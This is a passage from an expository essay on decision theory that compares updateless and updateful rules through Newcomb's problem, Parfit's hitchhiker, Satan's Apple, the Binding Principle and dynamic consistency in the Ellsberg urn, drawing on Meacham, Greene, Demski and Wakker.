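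The two versions can give different answers to Newcomb's problem, for the same reason that CDT and EDT do. If the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, the evidential version recommends taking one box and the causal version recommends taking both.

Dai's theory differs from both versions because it treats the agent as an algorithm. His AI works out what would follow if its algorithm returned a certain output, including what would follow through copies and accurate models of the algorithm, wherever they are and whenever they were made. A prediction made before the agent's birth can therefore depend on her choice, if the predictor based it on a good enough model of her. Meacham's formula doesn't mention algorithms and uses only the agent's initial credences about what would happen if she followed each strategy.

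Both theories use evidence at the same point. Meacham explains that his rule ranks strategies without using the agent's current credences, but that the acts a strategy lists depend on those credences.

Meacham gives a second formula for an agent who no longer knows or shares her initial outlook. It replaces her initial utilities with her current ones, and her initial credences with an average over those she now thinks she might have had. For example, if she used to care only about the happiness of others and now cares only about money, the first formula still ranks her strategies by how much happiness they produce, while the second ranks them by money.

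Both formulas assume that the agent will follow whichever strategy she picks, and Meacham acknowledges that this can lead to bad advice. He describes an alcoholic who likes the local bar's atmosphere but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so she should go according to cohesive decision theory. Under ordinary expected utility theory she should stay at home, because the calculation includes the probability that she will drink once she is inside.

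*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) develops another theory of this family and names Dai and Meacham among those who had similar ideas. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best outcome. A prediction counts as depending on her choice if the predictor has in effect computed the same function. A mere statistical correlation between her choice and some other fact does not count as dependence.

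### Two transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, updateless rules give a different answer from both CDT and EDT. The prediction needs a careful definition because it affects what the agent sees, which may in turn affect what she does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a version in which box A always holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor believes that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, B is empty.

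Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume for the original problem. The chance that B is full is then 99% if the agent's policy is to take only B when it is full, and 1% if her policy is to take both.

| If B is full, take | If B is empty, take | Chance that B is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | B alone | 99% | $990,000 |
| B alone | both | 99% | $990,010 |
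| both | B alone | 1% | $10,010 |
| both | both | 1% | $11,000 |

As in Gibbard and Harper's version, agents who follow CDT or EDT take both boxes whatever they see. The EDT agent does so because its choice gives no further evidence about the money once it has seen whether the money is there. Both agents follow the policy in the last row, so they nearly always find B empty and average $11,000.

An updateless agent selects the second row. If B is full, she takes it alone and leaves the $1,000 she can see. If B is empty, as it is 1% of the time, she takes both boxes. Her response to an empty box doesn't affect the prediction, so she has no reason to give up the $1,000 there. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, functional decision theory does better in this problem than in the original one because the agent has more information. With these figures, she gains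 an average of $10. In the original problem, she can't tell when the predictor has made a mistake, so she always takes one box and averages $990,000.

The updateless agent has an advantage even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the second row is worth $1,000 + $999,000*p* and the last row is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). The second row is worth more whenever *p* is above about 50.03%.

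These figures assume that the chance of a full box varies with the policy. On Dai's theory it varies because the predictor models the agent's algorithm, and on the evidential version of Meacham's theory because her policy is evidence about the prediction. On the causal version, if her policy can't affect the prediction, the chance is the same in all four rows and the last row is best, so an updateless agent can still take both boxes.

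Philosophers disagree about whether the second row describes a rational agent. Meacham himself lists taking one box in this case among the counterintuitive consequences of the evidential version. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that it is rational to take both boxes because this guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. He could accept every figure in the table and still deny that the agent should use it to decide once she has seen what is in the boxes.

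## Is wanting to bind yourself in advance a reason to act as if you had?

An updateful agent would pay in advance for a contract that forced her to give Omega the $100 if the coin lands tails, but she refuses to hand it over without one. Under updateless rules, she should hand over the $100 either way. Defenders of these rules think her wish for the contract is enough to show that refusing is a mistake, while critics think it shows only that contracts are useful.

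### The argument in premises

The defenders' argument can be set out in five steps.

1. An agent can foresee that she will later make a certain choice, and she would pay now to fix a different one.
2. Her tastes will not change in the meantime, and she will draw the right conclusions from whatever she learns.
3. If both of these are true, her way of choosing is at fault.
4. If she made the different choice of her own accord, she would get everything that binding herself would get her, and save the cost.
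5. So she should make the different choice even when nothing binds her.

The premise about stable tastes excludes people who have good reason to distrust their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to distort what he wanted, so his wish to be tied is no evidence against his way of choosing.

She can get the same benefit without binding herself if whoever sets her payoff can foresee a free choice as well as a forced one, as Omega can. But a lender who can't judge a stranger's character will want a contract, so even an updateless borrower has to sign one.

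The opening premise needs rewording for counterfactual mugging, because the agent learns of the game too late to want a contract. We can say only that she would have wanted one if someone had told her in time.

The argument depends most on the premise that her way of choosing is at fault. Someone can accept every other premise and still think that she chooses well at both times and is just unlucky to have no contract.

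### Regret before and after the choice

The argument is about regret that an agent foresees before she chooses. Regret afterwards is much more common, and even a good plan can produce it. On 10 of her 40 cloudy mornings, the umbrella owner carries her umbrella and the day stays dry, so she gets 7 when she could have had 10. She may regret taking it, but this gives her no reason to change the plan.

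An updateless agent avoids foreseeable regret, since she never expects to make a choice she now wants to prevent. She may still feel regret after paying Omega. Her position is harder than the umbrella owner's, because she knows as she hands over the $100 that she will get nothing for it, whereas the umbrella owner didn't know the day would stay dry.

An updateful agent, by contrast, is unhappy before the toss, when she foresees that she will refuse to pay, and content after tails, when she keeps her money. If she had signed a contract to pay, then after tails she would pay up to $100 to have it torn up. Binding therefore enforces her earlier preference without resolving its conflict with her later one. The argument needs a reason why the earlier preference should take priority when there is no contract, and this depends partly on whether a later self owes anything to an earlier self's plan.

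### Parfit's hitchhiker

Counterfactual mugging is a hard case for the defenders because the agent pays for a prize she will never receive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the agent receives the benefit before deciding whether to pay.

A traveller's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver around would take her home for a reward, but she has no money with her and can only promise to pay when they arrive. She cannot lie convincingly. Once she is home, paying will gain her nothing, so she expects that she won't pay. The driver can tell that she doesn't expect to keep her promise, and leaves her there.

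Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, fills in the details. The traveller cares only about getting home and keeping her money, so gratitude and promises don't count. She has no way to bind herself, and the driver has no way to punish her. The reward is $1,000 and the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. Her chance of rescue is 90% if she would pay and 10% if she would not. The two policies are then worth

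Pay: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

Refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

The best plan here differs from the act that looks best after updating, because her policy changes how likely she is to reach home and face the choice. Once she is home, the rescue is a settled fact, and followers of both CDT and EDT keep the $1,000.

Parfit's traveller can't help revealing her beliefs, but Greene argues that the case depends on reliable prediction, because the driver wants to know what she will do. He has no interest in her beliefs as such, or in her present intentions, because she might change her mind on the way.

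Greene contrasts this with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers $1,000,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon, whether or not they then drink it. Greene thinks that updateful agents do as well as anyone else in this case, since they have reason to form the intention before midnight and to drop it afterwards. (Whether a person can intend something she expects to have no reason to do is a separate puzzle.) If the billionaire paid only those he predicted would drink, updateful agents would not get the money.

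Suppose the traveller can phone a lawyer from the desert. For $500, the lawyer will draw up a contract under which she forfeits $5,000 if she fails to pay the driver. The contract would lead her to pay, which raises her prospects from $100,000 to $898,600, so an updateful traveller signs it. But a traveller who would pay without a contract has prospects of $899,100. It seems pointless to spend $500 to force herself to do something she could simply do.

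A follower of CDT can answer that signing the contract causes the driver to rescue her, while paying him at home causes only the loss of $1,000. She buys the contract because she predicts that she won't pay without it, and she treats this prediction as a fact about the future, like a weather forecast. Her answer is consistent, but it assumes that a rational person would refuse to pay at home, which the defenders deny. The lawyer's fee makes her position look wasteful but doesn't prove it wrong.

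### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003; published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne deny that a foreseeable disaster has to be the agent's fault. Their central example involves no predictor and no surprising news.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham assigns the first piece a value of 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10.

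| Pieces Eve takes | Total utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first only | 0.5 |
| The first three | 0.875 |
| The first ten | about 0.999 |
| All of them | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Suppose that her choice about one piece neither influences her choices about the others nor gives any evidence about them. If she is going to take only finitely many other pieces, she can take the first piece too and still stay in the garden. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes the first. In both cases, taking the first piece is better by 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so followers of CDT and EDT take them all and end up with −9, an outcome they can foresee before the first offer.

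Arntzenius and colleagues treat two versions of the case separately. If Eve must choose all her pieces at the start, they think it would be absurd to take every piece, since she could do better by taking none. With finitely many choices, an option that is better whatever else one does always belongs in the best combination. With infinitely many choices it may not, because there may be no best combination. Eve can improve on any finite number of pieces by taking one more.

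If Eve chooses piece by piece, it matters whether she can bind herself. If she can, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. But the commitment would have to be perfect. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping and taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

If Eve can't bind herself, she might still resolve to stop after a million pieces. But when Satan offers the next one, taking it is better than refusing, so she drops her resolution. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their words, such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject the idea that a series of rational choices could be irrational as a whole, because a person faces only one decision at a time.

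To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he does best for Eve by taking piece 37. All the others reason the same way, so Eve ends up with every piece and has to leave, although nobody gave bad advice.

Whether this comparison is fair to Eve depends on how much her resolutions influence her later choices. In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins. They grant that if Fred could make success more likely by forming an intention at the start, he would be irrational not to form it. Eve's resolution is harder to keep than his, since every piece gives her a reason to break it. But their verdict on Eve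 applies only if her resolutions have no influence at all on her later choices, and many people's resolutions do have some.

The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that Eve's choices are independent. On Dai's theory, she would ask what happens if her algorithm returns "take" for every offer, or "stop" after the hundredth, and she would never consider one piece while treating her choices about the rest as fixed.

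### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns the defence into a general rule, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne never state the principle, but Meacham reports that they confirmed this reading in correspondence.

He first shows that the principle has consequences that the three authors, who are causal decision theorists, might not welcome. In the baseball bets, which Arntzenius later used against EDT, a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictor. With the transparent boxes, she would commit to taking one box before looking. The principle therefore excuses EDT in both cases. It doesn't excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor filled the boxes before the agent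 was born, because even if she could bind herself, she would see nothing to gain by it once the boxes were filled.

Meacham's main objection is that adding the power to bind changes the problem. An agent with this power has extra acts available at every stage, one for each plan she could commit to. If a theory gives a bad result for an agent who lacks these acts, the fact that she would do fine with them doesn't make the result any better.

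He supports this with an argument about Gibbard and Harper's case Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. Whichever city the man leans towards, he has reason to think that Death is there, so CDT favours the other.

Some defenders of CDT replied that the trouble disappears if the man can toss a coin that Death cannot foresee. Meacham answers that this is a different and much easier problem. The coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost zero to 50%. Such a coin would be useful, but a decision theory should also give good advice to people without one, just as it should to people who don't know everything.

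A longer version of the story, which Meacham takes from Reed Richter, shows why binding needs the same scrutiny. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before jackals come out to eat him. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, and turns back. If he follows CDT, he wanders in the desert for four hours and then hurries to the closer city. He knows all this when he sets out. He could avoid the wandering by binding himself to one city, or by just walking there.

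This example also shows a difference between coins and binding. The coin gives the man a chance of survival that he could not get by choosing a city, whereas binding gives him nothing new, since he could already walk to a city in an hour. Similarly, Eve could already stop after a hundred pieces. This difference helps Meacham, because it is harder to blame an agent's loss on her inability to bind herself when she could have avoided it by ordinary acts. Arntzenius and colleagues can reply that no single act of Eve's secures the good outcome. To stop after a hundred pieces, she has to refuse infinitely many more, and she controls each refusal only when that piece is offered.

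Meacham suspects that the Binding Principle gets its appeal from the idea that "ought" implies "can". If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold the result against any particular rule. He accepts this, but thinks it doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules do avoid such results. Under his own cohesive decision theory, an Eve who can't bind herself may still stop while she is in the garden.

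Since there is no best plan, Meacham counts any plan as acceptable if its value is close enough to the upper limit of 1. He notes that his rule then permits Eve to stop at some point but doesn't require it. For every piece, some acceptable plan includes taking it, so she could follow an acceptable plan at each step and still take them all. She can be sure of avoiding this only if she sticks to one plan, just as Dai's agent needed a fixed rule for breaking ties. According to Meacham, some rival theories do require her to stop if she has planned to. One is Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, on which an agent carries out a plan because she adopted it.

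A critic may ask why an agent like Eve should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her present ones. Meacham thinks it is hard to press this objection without begging the question. If "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility now, the critic has assumed the standard theory. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already being reasonable by her present standards. Meacham would choose between the theories by asking which gives the intuitively correct answers across many cases.

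His objection succeeds against the Binding Principle as a general excuse, but it doesn't establish that Eve chooses wrongly. Someone could give up the principle and still defend her with the adviser argument, which assesses each choice on its merits. Meacham counts the disaster as only one mark against the standard theories, to be weighed against the problems with his own, and allows that a standard theory may still be better overall.

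The disagreement also affects money-pump arguments, which philosophers use to show that some preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that together leave her worse off for certain. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that Eve is open to a money pump although her preferences have no obvious defect. They consider binding among the possible solutions and conclude that if such solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. The argument from foreseeable regret is similar, since it also infers a fault from a loss the agent could foresee. Its defenders could say that such inferences fail only when there are infinitely many choices, so the argument would still apply to the hitchhiker.

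### Judging a rule by its results

Greene thinks a way of deciding is rational if, given the agent's beliefs, it reliably produces what she values. This standard doesn't rely on intuitions about particular cases. Under standard theories, she should choose whatever is best at the time of decision, but he argues that people who can be predicted are less successful than they could be if they decide this way. Under his alternative, inceptive maximization, she should follow the plan that was best when evaluated from the beginning.

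Suppose that two hundred travellers break down in the desert, of whom a hundred would pay and a hundred would refuse. With Greene's probabilities, the typical results are as follows.

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number rescued | 90 | 10 |
| Average result for all 100 | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| Average result for those rescued | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

Payers do nearly nine times as well as refusers among all travellers who break down, but refusers do better by $1,000 among those who get home and face the choice. Greene's standard supports paying only if success is measured over the whole group. A defender of updating will say that the traveller at home already knows which row applies to her.

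Greene counts everyone because he wants a concept of rationality that explains what happens to people. Among agents with equally accurate beliefs, he says, we should be able to predict that the rational ones will tend to do better. On the standard view, we often have to predict the opposite. He also expects people who follow the standard rules to keep getting bad results and, over time, to switch to rules that work.

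The usual reply, from Gibbard and Harper, is that a predictor who rewards irrational behaviour will make irrational people rich, but their wealth is no evidence of what is rational. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent with itself. The reply is also less convincing about the hitchhiker than about Newcomb's boxes, because the driver wants to be paid, like anyone who provides a service on credit, and isn't trying to reward irrationality.

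Greene thinks such cases are common. People make predictions about one another when they decide whom to marry, promote or release on parole, and the predictions needn't be very accurate. With the hitchhiker's stakes, if the driver judged both kinds of traveller correctly just 50.1% of the time, travellers who pay would still do better than those who don't, by about $1,500 on average.

He even finds a case that involves only one person. A runner who usually does four laps can't face them today, so she makes a deal with herself to do three. She knows that after three laps a fourth will probably seem like a good idea. If she expects to give in and run it, the deal no longer motivates her and she stays at home, so she gets her three laps only if she is someone who would stop at three.

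### Average performance and shared purpose

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care*, an essay online by April 2026, argues against a tempting way to end the dispute, which is to say that updateless theories identify the best policy, updateful theories identify the best act, and the two never disagree. On this view, the traveller could say that refusing is the right act, but that it is better to be the sort of person who pays. Demski finds a similar view in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

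Demski's first argument depends on what a decision problem is. Philosophers usually describe one by listing what the agent believes, what she wants and which acts are open to her. He calls this a decision-point, and thinks it suits someone giving advice. A designer needs more, because she wants to put a complete decision procedure into a situation and see what happens. The procedure may be used at several decision-points in that situation, including some that Omega only imagines.

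In a familiar test case, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Followers of CDT who enjoy smoking will smoke. But if they know this about themselves, they can't believe that the statistics apply to them, because they smoke whether or not they have the lesion. The problem looks fine as a list of beliefs and options, but a self-aware follower of CDT can't face it. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of her situation and then fault her choice.

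He therefore asks that problems be calibrated, and defines calibration in two ways. Observation calibration requires the agent's probabilities after an observation to match the true probabilities given that observation. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition, because an agent who sees tails is certain that the coin landed tails, and she is right. When the coin has landed heads, Omega may also consult her procedure about what to do on seeing tails.

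The stricter definition, subjective-state calibration, also counts the occasions when Omega is only imagining her. She must then allow for the chance that she is in Omega's imagination, which may give an updating agent reason to pay. Demski leans towards the looser definition because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could come to think the two are equally general.

The peace offer fails if one accepts the looser definition and judges procedures by their average performance. The only question is then how well a procedure does on a given problem, and in counterfactual mugging a procedure that pays does better on average than one that refuses. Demski concludes that updateless decision theory is optimal under these assumptions.

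The argument depends mostly on the assumption about average performance, which a defender of updating can reject for the same reason that she rejects Greene's count of travellers. She wants to know what to do after tails, and she can't learn that from an average over both sides of the coin. Demski's designer has a good reason to care about the average, since she builds the procedure before anyone tosses the coin, but an agent who has seen tails is in a different position.

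David Lewis objected to calibration for a different reason. He wanted decision theory to guide people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that this makes sense for an adviser, but that a designer has no reason to build in a flaw. He accepts that real agents are often badly mistaken about their circumstances, and thinks a better theory would replace calibration with an account of how agents learn.

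Demski also points out a drawback of the updateless approach. CDT and EDT require only the agent's current beliefs and options (and, for CDT, some causal information). An updateless agent also needs a prior, which the problem doesn't specify. Each calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them.

His other argument doesn't depend on which of the two definitions is used. In nature, he says, an agent is a large collection of parts that serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. The parts of an agent mostly don't work against one another, and he argues that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other either. He suggests one way to make this precise, which is to say that a procedure conflicts with itself if some alternative would be better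 from the viewpoint of every decision-point involved.

By this test, Eve is in conflict with herself when she takes the whole apple, because at every offer she would rather end up with a hundred pieces and stay in the garden. The traveller who buys the lawyer's contract also fails the test. If she paid the driver without it, she would be $500 better off from her viewpoint both in the desert and at home.

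But a traveller who buys no contract and then refuses to pay doesn't fail the test. In the desert she prefers that she pay, but at home she prefers to refuse, so neither choice is better from both viewpoints. Refusing Omega doesn't fail the test either, since the agent's only decision comes after tails, when she prefers to keep her $100. Demski accepts this result. He suggests that an agent may be unsure which possible worlds she should care about, and that if she cares only about the real one, she may treat the result of the coin toss as settling what matters to her, and refuse. An agent with no such uncertainty about her values would pay.

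## Does consistency over time require weighing outcomes that can no longer happen?

An agent who pays Omega after tails gives weight to a prize she has already lost. Economists reached the same issue by studying people whose preferences don't fit expected utility. Such people can abandon their plans even when no predictor is involved, and some economists concluded that these people can stay consistent only by giving weight to outcomes that can no longer happen.

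### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

At home, Meacham's alcoholic ranks three possible evenings from best to worst: going to the bar and not drinking, staying at home, and going to the bar and drinking. Once inside the bar, she prefers drinking to not drinking. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* uses a decision tree of this shape to compare three ways of choosing.

- A naive agent picks the plan that looks best and takes it for granted that she will carry it out. She goes to the bar meaning not to drink, then drinks, and has the worst of the three evenings.
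- A sophisticated agent predicts what she would do at the bar and picks the best plan that she will in fact carry out. She stays at home.
- A resolute agent goes to the bar and doesn't drink, because that was her plan.

The economist Robert Strotz described the problem in 1955–56 for people whose tastes change over time. Siniscalchi quotes his advice to choose "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Strotz doubted that anyone could keep to a better plan without a way to bind herself. McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent could keep to such a plan without being bound.

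McClennen compared the three approaches using three requirements, which Verbeek sets out. The first, dynamic consistency, requires that the plan an agent adopts stay acceptable while she carries it out. The second requires her to aim for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or in a series. The third, separability, requires her to treat the options that remain at each point as if she were facing them for the first time.

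| | Carries out the plan she adopts | Aims for what she would pick in a single choice | Judges the remaining options afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | No |

The economists' version of dynamic consistency is stricter than McClennen's because it concerns the plan an agent ranked best, even if she never adopted it. The sophisticated agent ranks going and not drinking highest but knows that she would drink. So she is consistent in McClennen's sense but not in the economists'.

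### Why consistency and separability lead to expected utility

Economists call separability "consequentialism". The economist Galanis defines it to mean that an agent's preferences after receiving some news do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not occur. The agreement theorem's condition of separate payoffs is different because it concerns the decision problem, not the agent's preferences.

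Suppose two bets on a coloured ball would pay the same amount if the ball were blue. An agent with separable preferences ignores that amount when she ranks the bets after learning that the ball is not blue. If she is also dynamically consistent in the economists' sense, she ranks the bets the same way before the news as after it, so the amount on blue can't affect her earlier ranking. This is the sure-thing principle, a central axiom in Leonard Savage's derivation of expected utility.

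Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, describes economists' surprise when Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that requirements on choices over time essentially imply expected utility for single choices too. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gives a formal proof that covers both expected utility and Bayesian updating. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, states the part about updating. An agent who maximises expected utility after every piece of news satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability exactly when she conditions her prior on the news.

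An agent who departs from expected utility or from conditioning must therefore give up consistency or separability. (The proofs also assume that she values a gamble in several stages by its overall probabilities. A few economists give up this assumption instead.)

An agent can give up separability and still be inconsistent. Kovach studies a conservative updater, who mixes her prior probabilities with her conditioned ones. Suppose the umbrella owner gives her prior a weight of 60%. On a clear morning, her probability of rain is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 16.7%, or about 30.7%. Going without an umbrella is then worth 6.93 and carrying one is worth 7, so she carries it, although her best plan was to leave it at home on clear mornings, as an updateless agent would. The cloudy mornings still affect her choice after she has ruled them out, but they lead her to depart from her plan.

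### The Ellsberg urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how an agent may have to choose between the two requirements. The urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in a proportion she doesn't know. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays $90.

Suppose the agent ranks bets by worst-case expected utility. She calculates a bet's average utility for each possible mix of green and blue balls, and values the bet at the lowest average.

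| Bet | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $90 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Green | $0 | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Red or blue | $90 | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| Green or blue | $0 | $90 | $90 | $60 |

A bet on green is worth nothing if all 60 balls are blue, while a bet on green or blue has a 60 in 90 chance of winning whatever the mix. She therefore prefers red to green, and green-or-blue to red-or-blue. Many people choose this way, but no single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The first would require red to be more likely than green, and the second would require green to be more likely than red.

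Now suppose she learns, before placing her bet, that the ball is not blue. The red-or-blue bet now pays the same as the red bet, and the green-or-blue bet pays the same as the green bet, so both of her choices are now between red and green.

If her preferences are separable, she must choose the same colour in both cases, which breaks one of her plans. To keep both plans, she has to let her bet depend on what blue would have paid, even though she knows the ball isn't blue. She has to bet on red if blue would have paid nothing and on green if it would have paid $90.

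If she conditions each possible mix on the news, she abandons the plan for green-or-blue. With *g* green balls in the urn, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + *g*), which ranges from one third to 1, so the chance of green ranges from zero to two thirds. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth $30 and a bet on green is worth $0, so she bets on red. Beforehand, she would have paid up to $30 to be committed to betting on green.

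She planned to bet on green because the prize for blue acted as insurance. The fewer green balls there are, the more blue ones there must be. Once she hears "not blue", the insurance can't pay out, and the unknown number of green balls worries her again.

Both conditions of the agreement theorem hold here, since her payoff after the news depends only on the ball and her bet, and her plan has no effect on the draw. But the theorem also assumed that she maximises expected utility. Her dislike of unknown probabilities links the possible draws from the urn, whereas in Omega's game the problem itself links the two sides of the coin. Some real people may share her difficulty. Kovach cites an experiment of this kind by Dominiak and colleagues (2012), in which subjects violated both dynamic consistency and separability, and those who disliked unknown probabilities did so more often.

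### What each kind of agent gets from the urn

Siniscalchi adds a safe option, as in his earlier urn, and this separates the three kinds of agent. At the start, the agent can take the safe option, which pays $45 if the ball is red or green and $90 if it is blue, or she can wait. If she waits and the ball is blue, she gets $90. If it isn't blue, she is told so and then bets on either red or green, winning $90 if she is right.

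| Agent | What she does | Worst-case value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, planning to bet on green, then bets on red | $30 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the safe option | $45 |
| Resolute | Waits, then bets on green | $60 |

The sophisticated agent foresees that she would bet on red if she waited. Waiting is then worth only $30 to her, so she takes the safe $45. If a blue ball paid nothing under every option, the best plan would be to wait and bet on red, and all three agents would carry it out.

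Sophisticated choice can lead an agent to pay to avoid free information. Suppose she could choose between green-or-blue and red-or-blue either before or after hearing whether the ball is blue. If she chooses before, she gets a bet worth $60 to her, but if she hears first, she will end up with one worth $30. So she would pay not to hear the news, even though she is free to ignore it. Critics count this against sophisticated choice. Siniscalchi replies that paying makes sense for someone who knows that the news will change what she does.

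### Machina's defence of keeping the plan

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that agents like the Ellsberg bettor should stay consistent and give up separability. On his view, an agent has borne a risk even if the bad outcome never happened. Like a meal she has already eaten, that past risk can still affect what she wants next.

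In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy to give it to either, but she would rather let a coin decide than choose herself. She announces that Abigail will get it on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads. Benjamin points out that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance. If she judged her options afresh after each toss, she would always toss again and never hand over the treat.

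Few people would call the mother irrational, so separability can't be a requirement on every choice. But Wakker thinks the example proves little about attitudes to risk, because the mother cares about fairness and has made an announcement. Neither reason applies to the Ellsberg bettor, so if she bets on green because blue would have paid $90, she needs some other reason to count that payoff.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, offer updating rules under which an agent who dislikes unknown probabilities always carries out her best plan. Since the Ellsberg bettor faces the same choice after learning "not blue" in both problems, any such rule must depend on something besides what she learns. Their rules depend on the plan she made, the options she had, or both.

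In an example used to illustrate one rule, an agent thinks two mixes of balls are equally likely: 20 green and 40 blue, or 40 green and 20 blue. She dislikes not knowing which it is. If she conditions on "not blue", the mix with 20 green balls has a probability of 5/12, or 41.7%, whatever she planned. Under the rule, that probability depends on her plan.

| Planned bet | Weight on the mix with 20 green balls | Resulting chance of red | Bet after "not blue" |
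|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45.9% | 50.7% | Red |
| Green or blue | 37.6% | 49.3% | Green |

The differences are small but enough for her to carry out both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent choosing an update rule in advance would want one of this kind, because no other rule does better by her earlier preferences. In arguing for conditioning, Brown applied the same test to agents who maximise expected utility.

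If the weights are beliefs, however, the rule is hard to accept. Two people who started with the same beliefs and heard the same news would disagree about the chance of red only because they had planned different bets. Paying Omega doesn't require beliefs to depend on plans in this way, since an agent can be certain of tails and still pay. Treating the weights as a description of the agent's preferences avoids the difficulty, but then the rule describes her consistency and gives her no separate reason for it.

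### Wakker's objection

An agent who lets ruled-out outcomes count has to decide which ones. The usual method, which Wakker calls committed updating, is to find the best complete plan and hold fixed the part of it that no longer applies. He argues that this makes her ranking of two options depend on a third option that she may not have.

In his example, someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent can choose a gamble for $112, a gamble for $100, or $40 for certain. On tails, she can choose a gamble for $100 or $40 for certain. Each gamble has a 50% chance of paying nothing. She prizes certainty, and a standard model of such people gives the following values to her plans.

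| On heads | On tails | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $112 gamble | $100 gamble | 26.0 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |
| $112 gamble | $40 | 25.6 |
| $100 gamble | $100 gamble | 24.2 |
| $100 gamble | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | $100 gamble | 23.9 |

The best plan is to take the $112 gamble on heads and the $100 gamble on tails. The coin lands heads, so she takes the $112 gamble. We can compare her other two options on heads by keeping her plan for tails fixed at the $100 gamble. The $100 gamble on heads is then worth 24.2 and the certain $40 is worth 23.9, so she prefers the $100 gamble.

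But suppose the $112 gamble had never been available. Her best plan would have been to take $40 whether the coin landed heads or tails, and after heads she would have taken the $40. So an option that she would reject or couldn't have reverses her ranking of $40 and the $100 gamble. Wakker finds the method contradictory because it sets the $112 gamble aside on heads but keeps a choice on tails that made sense only because that gamble was available.

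He instead proposes strategic updating, in which the agent rates each option by the best complete plan that contains it. The $40 on heads then scores 25.7 and the $100 gamble scores 24.2, with or without the $112 gamble. Dai made a similar fix when he moved from single responses to whole policies.

Wakker proves that strategic updating always selects what a resolute agent would choose anyway. But strategic updating does show that she must consider what she would have chosen, as well as what she would have received, in the case that did not happen. In principle, her choice depends on every past event that might have gone differently. Machina suggested that she could ignore distant events once their influence on her future had faded.

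Wakker also discusses an uncomfortable consequence, which the example of the mother can illustrate. Suppose she had announced nothing before the toss. After heads, she could give the treat to Benjamin and say that Abigail would have had it on tails. Under strategic updating, this is as good as any fair toss. Wakker concedes that readers may dismiss such "vacuous promises", but he thinks they are then objecting to resolute choice itself, not to his way of updating.

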